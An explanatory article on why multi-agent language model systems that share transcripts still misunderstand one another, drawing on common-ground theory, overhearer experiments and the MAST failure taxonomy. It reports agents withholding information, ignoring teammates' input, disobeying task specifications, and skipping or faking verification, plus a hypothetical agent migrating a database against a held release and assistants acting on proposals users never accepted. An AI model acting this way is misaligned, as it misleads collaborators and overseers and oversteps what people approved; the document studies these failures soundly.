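# Shared transcripts without shared understanding in multi-agent language model systems

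## What agents share when they share a transcript

In a multi-agent language model system, several language models pass text to one another as they work on one job, such as reviewing a code change, sorting security alerts or researching a question. They usually share some record, perhaps a chat log or a set of notes. Models with the same text often act on it in compatible ways. When they don't, the problem can be hard to spot, because every model has the record and nothing in it looks wrong.

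An *agent* is a language model run in a loop. The model produces text, a program carries out any action specified in that text, such as a search or a file edit, and the result goes back to the model. An agent also has instructions and a memory of what it has done. An *instance* is one running copy of a model, so three agents may be three instances of the same model with different instructions. Apart from what it learned in training, a model has only its *context*, which is all the text it receives when it produces its next output. Contexts have a maximum length. The *harness* is the program around the model that assembles the context, runs the tool calls and determines which of them take effect.

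An agent can have access to a log without having the log in its context, and only the text in its context can affect its next output. *Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering post from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a system that separates the log from the context. The system keeps the full log of events in storage, and the harness adds to it but never edits it. To build a context, the harness fetches parts of the log and may transform them first. When a job outgrows the context, a step called compaction replaces older messages with a summary, and the originals are recoverable only if the system has stored them. From here on, a *shared transcript* means a record of messages and actions that several agents have in their contexts, in whole or in large part.

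### How information travels between agents

Agents share the most in a group chat. In the Agent Framework, Microsoft's toolkit for building multi-agent systems, an orchestrator picks the next speaker and broadcasts each reply to all the other agents, so every agent has the whole conversation before its turn. Each agent still has its own session, which the orchestrator keeps synchronised, and its own private instructions. In Microsoft's example, one agent has instructions to write catchy slogans and the other has instructions to criticise slogans.

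A common message pool, or message bus, is more selective. Agents publish messages under topics, and a router delivers each message to the agents that subscribe to its topic. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) gives the example of a triage agent that sends network alerts to one investigating agent and credential alerts to another. Each investigator sees only what arrives under its own topics. If the router drops or misfiles a message, nothing crashes, and the agent that should have received it has no sign that anything is missing.

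When agents send direct messages, most of the team doesn't see them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, has an experimental feature in which one session leads and several others work as its teammates. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* explains that a new teammate starts with the project's standing instructions and a prompt from the lead, but not the lead's earlier conversation. Teammates write to one another by name, and to reach everyone they must send the message separately to each recipient. Recipients aren't shown who else received the same message.

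These teams also share a task list, which is a small example of a shared repository, a store of code, data or notes that every agent can read and write. *Context Engineering 2.0* (2025) describes this as indirect communication. Each agent has in its context only the parts of the store it has opened, as they were when it opened them. It can't see work that another agent has started but not yet written down. It may also miss finished work, because Anthropic acknowledges that teammates in Claude Code sometimes fail to mark a task as completed, which leaves the tasks that depend on it blocked.

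Summaries carry the least information. A subagent works in its own context and returns a summary of its findings to the lead agent. The lead receives the conclusion but not the search behind it, and one subagent's discovery normally reaches another only if the lead identifies it as important and passes it on. Anthropic warns that critical details often disappear after several such hand-offs.

### Common ground and the work of grounding

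Philosophers and psychologists of language have studied a version of this problem in ordinary conversation, where two people can hear the same sentence and understand it differently. They say that mutual understanding depends on *common ground*, which is roughly what the participants take to be mutually understood and accepted.

*Common Ground* (Stalnaker, 2002) defines a proposition as common ground in a group if all members accept it for the purpose of the conversation, all believe that all accept it, all believe that all believe that all accept it, and so on. To accept a proposition is to treat it as true for some reason. Belief is the most common reason but not the only one. Suppose Alice mentions "the man drinking a martini" and Bob knows that the glass holds Perrier. Bob may let it pass because the description still picks out the right man. It then becomes common ground that the man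 is drinking a martini, although Bob does not believe it. In the simplest picture, the common ground is the set of propositions accepted in this way, and each unchallenged assertion adds to the set.

People can be wrong about what is in the set. Stalnaker calls a context defective when the participants presuppose different things, and adds that all of them may believe the context is sound when it is defective. This can happen even when they share the same words. In another of his examples, Alice gestures towards some women and says "she is the senior senator from California", but Bob cannot make out which woman she means. It is public as soon as Alice speaks that she has spoken and what words she used, but Bob still does not know what she meant by them.

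Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, explain how people reach the state Stalnaker describes, a process they call *grounding*. Each contribution to a conversation has a presentation phase, in which a speaker says something to a partner, and an acceptance phase, in which the partner gives evidence of having understood it. In a recorded exchange they use as an example, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car, Barbara says "have a car?", Alan says "yeah", and Barbara says no. Clark and Brennan argue that until she answers, Alan has uttered a question but has not yet succeeded in asking her one.

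They distinguish four states the hearer may be in: she did not notice the utterance (state 0), noticed it but did not hear it correctly (state 1), heard it correctly but did not understand it (state 2), or understood what the speaker meant (state 3). Both parties aim at the mutual belief that the hearer is in state 3 "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". Understanding is never perfect, and how much is sufficient depends on the task. Callers to British directory enquiries repeated the telephone number back more than 70 percent of the time, and for that purpose they only needed to get the digits right. Repeating an instruction word for word would establish only that the hearer had heard it correctly (state 2), not that she had understood it.

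On this account, silence is poor evidence of understanding. People look for positive evidence, most commonly acknowledgments ("uh huh"), continued attention, and a next turn that makes sense as a reply. How much effort each takes depends on the medium. Letters and email have what Clark and Brennan call reviewability, meaning that the reader can go back to the message, whereas speech fades. An agents' transcript is highly reviewable. Every agent receives the exact words, which gets them past states 0 and 1, but they still have to get from state 2 to state 3 themselves. Someone who overhears a conversation is in a similar position, because they hear every presentation but take no part in the acceptance, and psychologists have run experiments on this case.

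Language models seem to be rather bad at establishing common ground unprompted. *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents* (2026) cites earlier findings that text from language models presumes common ground and contains fewer grounding acts than human dialogue.

### Knowing, and knowing that the others know

The "and so on" in Stalnaker's definition matters, as a puzzle from logic shows. A fact *p* is *mutual knowledge* in a group if each member knows it. It is *common knowledge* if, in addition, each knows that each knows it, each knows that each knows that each knows it, and so on without end. (Despite its name, Clark and Brennan's "mutual belief" is closer to common knowledge.) "Knows" need not imply a mind here. Fagin, Halpern, Moses and colleagues ascribe knowledge from the outside to robots and even to wires in *Introduction and Overview*, the opening chapter of a textbook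 on reasoning about knowledge.

In the muddy children puzzle, some children have mud on their foreheads. Suppose exactly two of them, Alice and Bob, are muddy, and each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Their father says, "At least one of you has mud on your forehead," and then repeatedly asks whether either can tell if they are muddy. They answer truthfully and at the same time. Both say no the first time and yes the second.

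Alice reasons that if she were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and would have concluded from the father's statement that he was the muddy one. He said no, so she must be muddy. Bob reasons the same way from Alice's answer. The father told them nothing new, since each could already see a muddy forehead, yet without his statement both would keep saying no forever. Before he spoke, both children knew *p*, but neither knew that the other knew it. Alice had to allow that she might be clean, in which case Bob would have seen no mud and would not have known *p*. The public announcement supplied this missing level of knowledge and all the higher ones at once.

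The father's announcement had to be public. If he had whispered the same sentence to each child separately, they would all have heard it but made no progress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) makes the same point with email. Betty can tell Fred and Barney that she will be in town tomorrow in separate emails or in a joint one, but only the joint email makes her visit common ground between them. Messages that a Claude Code lead sends to its teammates one by one are like Betty's separate emails. So a common record can give every agent the fact *p* without giving any of them grounds to rely on the others having it.

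In *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*, Halpern and Moses prove that when message delivery is not guaranteed, exchanging messages cannot make anything common knowledge that would not have been so anyway. They give the example of two generals who must attack together but whose messages may not arrive. Every confirmation would itself need to be confirmed, so the generals never attack.

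A group can coordinate without the endless series. Theorists disagree about whether people ever have it, and some define mutual belief with only three levels, partly because nobody seems to hold infinitely many beliefs. How many levels a group needs depends on the task. Two muddy children need two levels. If each had secretly bugged the other and heard the father's whisper, each would know that the other knew, and they could solve the puzzle without common knowledge. For agents, a plain statement of who else has the record may help a lot. In *Beneath the Surface* (2026), two copies of a model received the same set of stories, were told which other player had them, and played a clue-giving game against models with no shared material. The stronger models benefited from the shared stories, either scoring better or giving fewer obvious clues.

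A broadcast makes it common knowledge that a sentence was sent, but not what the sentence means. Each agent may know that all the others have the sentence, and know that they know it, yet interpret it differently. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls one form of this *semantic divergence*, in which the parties use the same field names, status flags or units with different operational meanings.

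### One sentence, three agents

Suppose a manager posts an instruction to a group chat of three agents, A, B and C: "hold the release unless the tests pass, then migrate the database". One test is failing. All three agents reply "Understood".

A thinks both the release and the migration must wait for the tests to pass, so it holds both and repairs the failing test in the meantime. B reads the sentence as two steps in order, first hold the release and then migrate. The release is on hold, so B migrates the database at once. C assumes the order is tests, release, migration, so it also starts repairing the failing test. A would migrate as soon as the tests pass and C only after the release has gone out, but nobody can tell their plans apart yet because both are still working on the test.

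This is *silent divergence*, in which agents interpret the same record differently and the difference isn't apparent from their messages. An agent would have replied "Understood" under any of the three readings. If B had written "I will migrate now, since the release is on hold", the manager could have stopped it. The two repairs of one test are *duplicated work*, the same task done twice when once would be enough. B's migration is a *conflicting action*, one that undoes another agent's work or defeats its purpose. It changes the tables the tests run on, so A's repair for the old tables may fail on the new ones. If A then notices the migration and reverses it, B has reason to run it again.

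The duplicated repair and the early migration have different causes. When A opened the failing test, nothing in its context showed that C was about to do the same, and nothing in C's context showed what A was doing. The fact that would have prevented the duplication was *absent*. B, however, had the condition about the tests in its context, word for word, when it migrated. That fact was *underweighted*, meaning that it was present but B did not act on it.

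To distinguish missing information from underweighted information, one has to examine the agent's context at the moment it acted. A message removed by compaction is missing from that context even if it remains in the log. A note in a file the agent could have opened but didn't is also missing, although the agent may have left the file unopened because it underweighted an instruction to check it. Research on teams with shared records has also formalized the condition for missing information. The logic of the muddy children puzzle cannot represent underweighting, because its agents know every logical consequence of what they know. Fagin and colleagues call this logical omniscience and acknowledge that it is unreasonable to expect of real systems.

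The distinction matters for choosing a repair. If A and C had each announced which test they were taking before starting on it, one of them could have picked another. B already had the manager's sentence, so sending it again would have changed nothing. "Underweighted" is a coarse label because it covers both B's defensible reading of an ambiguous sentence and neglect of a clear one. If B says only "Understood", the transcript doesn't show which of the two occurred.

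## Experiments on people who overhear a conversation

Someone who overhears a conversation gets every word but can't ask questions. Psychologists have measured how much this reduces understanding, mostly with a task in which two people have to agree on what to call something that has no name.

In one early version of the experiment, Krauss and Weinheimer (1966) had speakers describe unfamiliar figures to a partner over the telephone, and the descriptions got shorter as the same figures came up again (recounted in Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley 2026, *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*). Repetition alone doesn't seem to produce this effect. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986, *Referring as a collaborative process*) note that in Krauss and Weinheimer's original 1964 study, speakers shortened their phrases only if the listener could speak in return. A speaker who hears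 nothing back has no evidence that a shorter phrase will be understood.

### How two people settle on a name

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs studied how the shortening happens. They sat two Stanford students on either side of an opaque screen and gave each the same 12 cards. Each card showed a tangram, a black silhouette made from seven basic shapes, which might look like a dancer, a rabbit or nothing in particular. One student, the director, had the cards in a target order. The other, the matcher, had to put her cards in the same order, and the two could talk as much as they needed. Eight pairs took part, and each completed six trials, with new card orders for each trial.

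On the first trial, one director described a figure as "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front". By the sixth, the director called it just "the ice skater". On average, directors used 41 words per figure on the first trial and 8 on the last, and their turns per figure fell from 3.7 to about one. The pairs misplaced only 2 percent of the figures.

The matcher did a good part of this work. In one exchange, the director called a figure the rabbit, and the matcher answered with a drawn-out "uh". Her hesitation prompted the director to add that the rabbit was asleep, with ears and a head pointing down, and the matcher said "okay". On the first trial, the director simply named the figure and the matcher accepted the name at once in only 18 percent of placements. By the fifth trial, this had risen to 88 percent.

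Pairs seem to have shortened their descriptions because they relied on names they had both already accepted. Part of the shortening could instead have come from having fewer figures left to tell apart as a pair worked through the cards, since a vaguer description would then be enough. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs checked this against the word counts within each trial. Directors used 4.6 fewer words with each successive position on the first trial, but only 0.4 fewer on the last. If the number of words depended only on how many figures were left, the drop should have been the same on every trial.

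Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs contrast their account with what they call the literary model of reference, in which speakers refer to things as if writing to distant readers, whose actions don't affect the choice of words. An agent that reads a log of other agents' messages is such a distant reader, but the messages were tailored to someone else.

### What the overhearer cannot do

In Schober and Clark (1989), one person told another how to arrange 12 complicated figures, while an overhearer tried to arrange the same figures by listening to their conversation. All three began as strangers with the same background information, so the addressee had no prior history with the speaker. In one version the overhearers worked from recordings, and in another all three people sat in the same room.

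Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) give the results in *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication*. (LVLMs are large vision-language models, which take pictures as well as text.) Addressees placed the figures almost perfectly. Overhearers who heard every word got about 80 percent right in the first round and about 90 percent by the fourth. "Late overhearers", who began listening in the third round, got 68 to 73 percent right.

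Schober and Clark's explanation is that addressees steer the talk until they understand it. The speaker and the addressee keep going until both have enough evidence that the addressee has the right figure, then move on whether or not the overhearer has it. The overhearer may recognise the figure early and have to wait, recognise it late and fall behind, or never recognise it and pick the wrong card.

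Missing earlier context can't explain why overhearers did worse in the first round. There was no earlier conversation to miss, yet those who listened from the start still fell about 20 points short of the addressees. Earlier context does matter, though, as the late overhearers ended up roughly 20 points below the level that the others had reached by the fourth round. The experiment therefore shows two separate disadvantages, missing the beginning and being unable to answer, and giving the listener the full record removes only the first.

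The late overhearers did badly even when they could stop and start the recordings, so the pace of live talk doesn't explain their difficulty. The recordings don't explain it either, because overhearers also did worse than addressees when everyone was in the same room.

Overhearers often make mistakes because they lack information that was never spoken. Suppose the matcher had said "okay" as soon as she heard "the rabbit". The director would have stopped there. An overhearer who saw no rabbit in any of the figures would have needed to hear about the ears and the drooping head, which nobody would have mentioned. Because the overhearer already has the complete transcript, sending more of it wouldn't help, but asking a question would. Some errors presumably came from inattention to adequate descriptions, and the accuracy figures don't separate these from errors caused by missing information.

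### Later experiments and some limits

Wang and colleagues cite three further studies, published between 1992 and 2008, in which overhearers did worse than the people taking part. One of them, by Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992), also looked at what happens when a listener later takes the matcher's place. Speakers treated these new partners much like novices and didn't assume that they understood a name just because they had heard it.

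Barr and Keysar (2002) had listeners settle on names for some objects with one speaker, and then brought in a second speaker who used the same names. The listeners found the objects about as quickly as before. This doesn't contradict Schober and Clark's result, because these listeners had taken part in settling the names, but it does suggest that once someone understands a name, they can easily follow it when a different speaker uses it.

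Outsiders can also work out a fair amount from reading. *Idiosyncratic but not opaque*, by Boyce, Prystawski and colleagues, found that newcomers can interpret the private names that groups invent in such games. *Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision–language models*, by Tan, Prystawski and colleagues (2025), extended that work. In the original games, groups of two to six people described 12 tangrams to one another in a chat window for six rounds. Nearly 400 outsiders then read the messages and tried to pick the right figure. They did fairly well from the start, even when the researchers shuffled together messages from different games. Phrases from the later rounds were harder to interpret out of order, because by then the groups had moved towards their own wording.

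These readers had written text in front of them, so they are closer to an agent with a log than Schober and Clark's listeners are. The readers' results suggest that the overhearer's handicap is a matter of degree. It should be small when the writers spell things out and larger once they have a shorthand.

### Models in the overhearer's place

An agent that reads a record it did not help to make is in much the same position as an overhearer, though some differences favour the agent. It can reread the text, and it may be an instance of the same model as the agent that wrote the messages. In a live group chat, it can usually stop being an overhearer by posting a question.

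Wang and colleagues tested whether having the whole transcript is enough to identify what the speakers are referring to. They used recordings from 2001 in which ten pairs of students matched photographs of dogs and baskets over four rounds, with 100 percent accuracy in every round. Seven models read the transcripts, looked at the photographs and tried to reproduce the director's order. The large commercial models averaged between 46 and 77 percent, depending on the model and the round. Unlike human overhearers, they didn't consistently improve as they read more conversations by the same pair.

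Part of the problem was probably visual, since accuracy also changed with the order of the photographs. But two follow-up tests suggest that handling the text was a problem too. When Wang and colleagues supplied the parts of the transcript about one object at a time, GPT-4o (an OpenAI model from 2024) gained about 16 points on the dogs, though its gain on the baskets was not significant. When they supplied all four rounds at once, its accuracy from the second round onward fell by 14 to 26 points. The descriptions it needed were in its context in both cases. It seems to have given them too little weight in the full transcript, although it also had the harder task of answering for all four rounds together.

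All seven models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones are much better at this kind of matching, so the percentages are out of date. The drop in accuracy when the model had more of the record is harder to dismiss, because teams of agents produce long records.

Tan and colleagues got more encouraging results from a different set-up. They gave four openly available models the chat messages from the tangram games. With no earlier messages, the models did only slightly better than chance. With the earlier rounds of the same game, they reached about 80 percent accuracy. With earlier rounds from other groups' games, they reached only 30 to 50 percent, and they also did poorly when the researchers removed the earlier messages about the figure being described. So the models had learned what that group called each figure, rather than just getting used to the task.

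However, Tan's models had the help of seeing the correct answer for each earlier message, whereas the human readers learned only whether their own guess had been right. A log that contains only messages lacks these answers, but recorded actions can partly replace them. If one agent writes "I'll take the flaky one" and the next entry shows it editing a particular test file, a later reader can tell which test it meant, though only after the work has begun.

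### Does it help to be a copy of the speaker?

Two strangers may see different things in the same tangram, whereas one might expect two instances of one model to see the same thing because they have had the same training. Zeng, Paige and colleagues (2026) raise this as a limitation of their experiment in *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication*, which paired each model with another instance of itself. They warn that such pairs may settle on an expression more readily than two different models or two people would.

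In one experiment, pairs of either GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.5 models matched baskets over five rounds in each of 40 sessions. Accuracy was high throughout. Although instructed to be informative but concise, the models kept writing long descriptions. GPT-5.5 pairs averaged about 710 words a round and GPT-5.2 pairs about 1,250, with only modest reductions over time. *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (2026) had earlier reported a similar result. Its model pairs began with about three times as many words as human pairs and never reduced that number, while the human pairs' accuracy rose from 80 percent to over 90 percent.

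When Zeng and colleagues told the models outright to use as few words as possible in later rounds, they complied. GPT-5.5 pairs used 76 percent fewer words than under the milder instruction, with accuracy still at 97.5 percent in the final round, and arrived at labels such as "rect picnic" and "tall cylinder". From the outside this looks like two people settling on "the ice skater". But when people shorten a name, the short form is evidence that they have come to rely on a shared view of the thing. Here the models shortened because the prompt told them to, so the short form is much weaker evidence. (The two prompts also differed in other ways, including the output format, and Zeng and colleagues don't attribute the whole difference to the one instruction.)

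Some of the sessions with lower accuracy showed silent divergence on a small scale. Both instances kept using a label like "dark round basket" from round to round, although it could fit more than one basket in the set.

Being a copy of the same model probably helps most when the difficulty is how a thing looks or what a phrase usually means. It should help less when the agents have different instructions or have opened different files, because their shared training doesn't include these. Long, explicit descriptions are a partial remedy that suits a reader who can't ask questions, and models produce them without much prompting. But they also fill up the context, which Wang's evidence suggests has its own drawbacks.

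### Whether models ask

An agent in a group chat can stop being an overhearer by asking what a message meant. In a 2024 study, Shaikh and colleagues measured how often language models perform grounding acts, such as asking for clarification or acknowledging what the other person has said. As noted earlier, they found that models produce fewer of these than people do and tend to presume common ground. The models they tested are several generations old, and the result is now mainly of historical interest. In 2025, Shaikh and colleagues again found a gap between people and models in how often they sought clarification.

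Poelitz and colleagues built their 2026 benchmark to look for the whole pattern that psychologists had described in human pairs. One partner, the Helper, sees a target arrangement of four pieces. The other, the Worker, has 24 pieces to choose from and can't see the target. Forty people, half as Helper and half as Worker, each did four puzzles with GPT-4.1 by typed chat. In half the pairs, the Helper also received snapshots of the Worker's progress. The same pieces reappeared from puzzle to puzzle, so a pair that agreed on names for them should have improved.

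The pairs with a shared view got more puzzles exactly right, as human pairs do. But neither group improved over the four puzzles. The pairs also talked about as much with the shared view as without it, whereas in earlier experiments human pairs talked more when they couldn't see each other's work, to make up for it. The shared view helped these pairs catch errors, but they don't seem to have used it to develop anything they could carry over to the next puzzle.

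Zeng and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 sometimes failed to clarify or repair a description when its partner asked it to, and failed to update its assumptions after a correction. The correction was in the model's context, so the model had given it too little weight. People were also more likely to adopt the model's names for the pieces than the model was to adopt theirs. The study is small, its model is now old, and Poelitz and colleagues compared their pairs with human pairs from other researchers' experiments, so it is better evidence of what to test for than of how current agents behave.

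More recent models have trouble with the related task of recognising from a record whether anyone accepted a proposal. In *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of long conversation histories between a user and an assistant. In both histories, the assistant proposed a standing arrangement, such as declining all cold sales pitches. The user agreed in one history and moved on to something else in the other. When a sales pitch later arrived, the assistant got credit only if it declined the pitch in the first case and asked the user in the second.

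With the full history available, four models, among them GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3.8-Flash, got between 3 and 14 percent of the pairs right. These were mostly small, inexpensive models, and larger ones may do better. One history contained the user's agreement and the other plainly did not, but the models mostly failed to act on the difference. More information could even make the results worse. When Chen and colleagues added the text of the proposals to one memory system that supplied the Qwen model, the share of ignored proposals that the model carried out anyway rose from 26 to 53 percent.

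When Chen and colleagues labeled each proposal to show whether the user had accepted it, Qwen's score rose from 9 percent with the proposals alone to 34 percent, and DeepSeek's rose from 7 to 41 percent. The Gemini model's score stayed near zero.

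## Failures in the agent frameworks of 2025 and the advice to share full traces

Agents that write software or operate apps together can go wrong in more ways than readers matching pictures. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), mostly at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to list these ways. They examined seven open-source frameworks, which are programs that give agents their roles and pass messages between them. Two of them, ChatDev and MetaGPT, imitate a software company, with agents playing the programmer, the tester and so on. In HyperAgent, a planner directs other agents that search a codebase, edit it and run tests. For the AppWorld benchmark, the researchers built a team in which a supervisor works with agents that each operate one app. The teams failed at 41 to 86.7 percent of their tasks, depending on the framework and the benchmark.

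Most of the teams ran on GPT-4, GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Newer models have long since surpassed these, so the rates are out of date. The individual cases are more useful now, because they show how an agent can lack a fact that a teammate has, or have the fact and fail to use it.

### From 150 logs to 14 kinds of failure

Six experts first read 150 traces from five of the frameworks. A trace is the log of one run, and these averaged more than 15,000 lines. Starting without a list of failures, the experts labelled whatever went wrong, compared the labels across systems and stopped when they found nothing new in further traces. They identified 14 failure modes and named the taxonomy MAST.

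To test whether people could apply the definitions consistently, three annotators separately labelled 15 of the traces, five at a time. After each round they discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. Their agreement in the final rounds averaged κ = 0.88.

Cohen's kappa, written κ, measures how far two annotators agree beyond what chance would produce. If *p*ₒ is the share of labels on which they agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by labelling at random at their usual rates, then

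κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Suppose two annotators each mark a particular failure in 15 percent of the traces. If they marked traces at random, they would agree 74.5 percent of the time (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15), mostly on traces where neither marks the failure. If they actually agree 94 percent of the time, κ is only about 0.76.

The figure of 0.88 is a little inflated because the annotators had just rewritten the definitions together. Agreement was 0.79 in a further round on two frameworks that had not been used to build the taxonomy.

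Cemri and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model label a larger set of 1,642 traces, with the definitions and some worked examples in its prompt. It matched the human labels 94 percent of the time (κ = 0.77). It missed 23 percent of the failures that people had marked, and about one in six of the failures it reported were false alarms.

The table gives the shares from the latest version of the paper, which differ from those in earlier versions. The shares add up to 100 percent, so each is a share of all the failures found, not of the runs.

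| Group | Share | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| System design issues | 44.2% | Repeating finished steps (15.7%); not recognising when to stop (12.4%); disobeying the task specification (11.8%); losing conversation history (2.8%); disobeying the assigned role (1.5%) |
| Inter-agent misalignment | 32.4% | Mismatch between reasoning and action (13.2%); task derailment (7.4%); failing to ask for clarification (6.8%); conversation reset (2.2%); ignoring another agent's input (1.9%); withholding information (0.85%) |
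| Task verification | 23.5% | Incorrect verification (9.1%); no or incomplete verification (8.2%); stopping too early (6.2%) |

The figures for the rarest failure modes are rough at best because of the annotator's error rate. Cemri and colleagues don't claim that the list is complete, and in 2026 other researchers drew up a separate taxonomy for debates between models.

### Facts that stayed with one agent

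The six failure modes under inter-agent misalignment are the ones relevant to shared records. In the published examples of three of them, one agent lacked something that another agent had or could have explained.

The clearest of these failures is *withholding information*. In one AppWorld run, the supervisor needed to log in to a phone app through the agent that operated it. The phone agent didn't mention that the app required usernames in a particular format, and the supervisor didn't ask. The logins kept failing, and eventually the task failed.

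The example of a *mismatch between reasoning and action* comes from HyperAgent, which was fixing a bug in Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. Pylint printed a long technical error instead of a short, readable one. The Navigator, the agent that searches the code, worked out the fix in its reasoning and drafted the new lines. But its message to the Planner only named the file and quoted part of the existing code. The Planner then proposed to investigate how to make the error message friendlier.

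Cemri's label describes the Navigator, whose message didn't match its reasoning. The Planner never received the repair. In another HyperAgent run, the Navigator again drafted a repair and sent only code excerpts, but the label there was withholding information. The table's 0.85 percent for withholding information therefore undercounts the cases where agents lacked facts their teammates had, because some of them are in the 13.2 percent for mismatches between reasoning and action.

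*Failing to ask for clarification* is a milder version. A user wanted five-star ratings for every song in their Spotify playlists. The Spotify agent asked the supervisor for an access token, a temporary code that an app issues after a login, but the supervisor supplied one of the user's stored passwords instead. The supervisor had the request in its context but apparently didn't understand it, much like the overhearer who hears "the rabbit" and sees no rabbit. Unlike the overhearer, it could have asked the Spotify agent what the request meant.

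### Facts in view that made no difference

An agent can also have the right answer in its context and fail to use it. Cemri and colleagues illustrate *ignoring another agent's input* with a problem about a painter who has 12 rooms to paint at seven hours each and has finished five. One agent answered that 14 hours of work remained. It was then asked to review another agent's solution, which correctly gave 49. Its review, with a stated confidence of 10 out of 10, said the other agent had made a calculation error and offered a "correct" calculation that also came to 49. The review agreed that the painter needed 49 more hours, but the agent still gave 14 as its final answer.

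*Task derailment* looks similar, but here the agents neglect the question itself. In one problem, Courtney estimates a concert audience at 48, and Kelly thinks this is 20 percent too high. The problem includes the true figure if Kelly is right, which is 40. The question is how large the audience was according to Courtney. The agents calculated how much Courtney had overstated the number and answered 8.

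A single run can contain both kinds of failure. In the second HyperAgent run above, the Navigator did not share its repair with the Planner. Another agent did tell the Planner that some test output was "just an example", but the Planner thanked it for running the test and carried on as if the test had passed.

The remaining mode, *conversation reset*, is harder to classify. In a HyperAgent run on a plotting bug, the Planner opened with a paragraph about finding the root cause and later repeated it word for word, as if the work in between hadn't happened. The log of its outputs doesn't show whether the earlier messages were still in its context.

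Cemri and colleagues acknowledge that withholding, ignoring and losing track of context can all look the same from outside, and that an automatic annotator may confuse failure modes with similar symptoms. We therefore can't tell from their shares whether missing facts or neglected ones caused more of the failures.

### What redesigning the teams achieved

Cemri and colleagues also tried to repair two of the frameworks. In ChatDev, the product chief sometimes ended a discussion with the chief executive before they had dealt with all the requirements. The researchers rewrote the role descriptions so that only the senior agent could close a conversation, and instructed the testing agent to look for edge cases. On 32 small programming tasks, the number of successful programs rose from 8 (25 percent) to 11 (34.4 percent). A change to the workflow helped more, raising the number to 13 (40.6 percent).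 It allowed work to end only after the chief technology officer agent had confirmed that the code satisfied every review, or after a maximum number of rounds. On HumanEval, a standard coding test, ChatDev already scored 89.6 percent, and the workflow change added about two points.

In AG2, a student agent and an assistant worked through 200 school mathematics problems. A clearer prompt with a verification step raised accuracy by about five points with both GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Replacing the pair with a problem solver, a coder and a verifier helped GPT-4o nearly as much, but the gain with GPT-4 was under one point and not statistically significant.

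These gains are modest, and the ChatDev ones rest on a handful of programs. But they show that some failures came from the design of the team, since the model stayed the same. Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better models alone won't remove the failures. They doubt that standard message formats will either, because agents failed even when they wrote to each other in ordinary language within one framework. In their view, agents need to get better at working out what other agents need to know.

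But their own data suggest that the model matters a great deal. They ran ChatDev 100 times on each of two openly available coding models. Agents ignored another agent's input in 42 runs with the weaker model, CodeLlama, and in 2 with the stronger one, Qwen2.5-Coder. They derailed in 76 runs with CodeLlama and 9 with Qwen2.5-Coder.

None of these trials gave the agents more of one another's records, so they leave open whether that would have helped.

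### Cognition's case for sharing everything

In June 2025 Walden Yan, co-founder of Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, published "Don't Build Multi-Agents", a post based on the company's own trial and error. Antonelli (2025), in *Context Engineering*, quotes its two principles. The first is "Share context, and share full agent traces, not just individual messages". The second is that actions carry implicit decisions, and conflicting decisions lead to bad results.

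In Yan's example, a team of agents has to copy Flappy Bird, a game in which the player steers a bird between green pipes. The lead agent assigns the background to one subagent and the bird to another. *Cognition / Devin*, a summary of Yan's principles, recounts that the first subagent misunderstands its part and builds a background in the style of Super Mario Bros. The second makes a bird that neither looks nor moves like the original. Another agent then has to combine the two.

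Yan argued that sending both subagents the original task isn't enough to fix the problem. A request often comes at the end of a long conversation, and the lead agent may also have opened files and chosen how to divide the work. Any of these details can affect how a subagent should interpret its subtask, so Yan advised sharing the whole trace.

Sharing the lead's full trace still doesn't make the parts fit. Subagents that know everything the lead knew now make a recognisable bird and a recognisable background, but in different visual styles, because neither can see what the other is drawing. Floyd, in *Your Multi-Agent System Is an Org Chart*, describes this second failure as quieter than the first. Choosing a style is an implicit decision that each subagent makes by drawing, without announcing it. The lead's trace couldn't have contained these decisions, because neither subagent had chosen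 a style when it received the trace.

The first version of the example shows why a subagent may need more of the past record. The second shows that agents working at the same time need a way to learn of decisions as they are made, which a copy of the past record can't provide.

Yan recommended avoiding the problem by having one agent do everything in sequence, so that each action follows from all the earlier ones. If the history grew too long, another model could condense it to the key events and decisions. Kellogg (2025) pointed out in *The Case Against Multi-Agents* that a system with a condensing model is already a multi-agent system.

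The two subagents could agree on a style before they start. In a passage of his post quoted in *My thoughts on their thoughts*, Yan argued that agents of the time couldn't manage this kind of long discussion much more reliably than a single agent could do the work. He also recalled earlier coding tools in which a large model described an edit and a small model carried it out. The small model often got the edit wrong because of slight ambiguities in the instructions. It had the full instructions, so this failure is more like the manager's ambiguous sentence about the release than the bird and the background.

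### Anthropic's case for separate contexts

That same month, Anthropic described a research product that did roughly the opposite. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent* explains that a lead agent plans a search and delegates it to several subagents, which work in parallel, each with its own context.

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* compares this team with a *single-agent baseline*, in which one agent does the whole task. On an internal set of research questions, Claude Opus 4 with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2 percent. One question asked for every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team found the answers by dividing the job among subagents, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

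Early versions of the multi-agent research system started too many subagents for simple questions and ran redundant searches, according to ZenML's *Building a multi-agent research system for complex information tasks*. The lead agent's instructions could be as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". Given that instruction, one subagent looked into the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others both investigated the supply chains of 2025.

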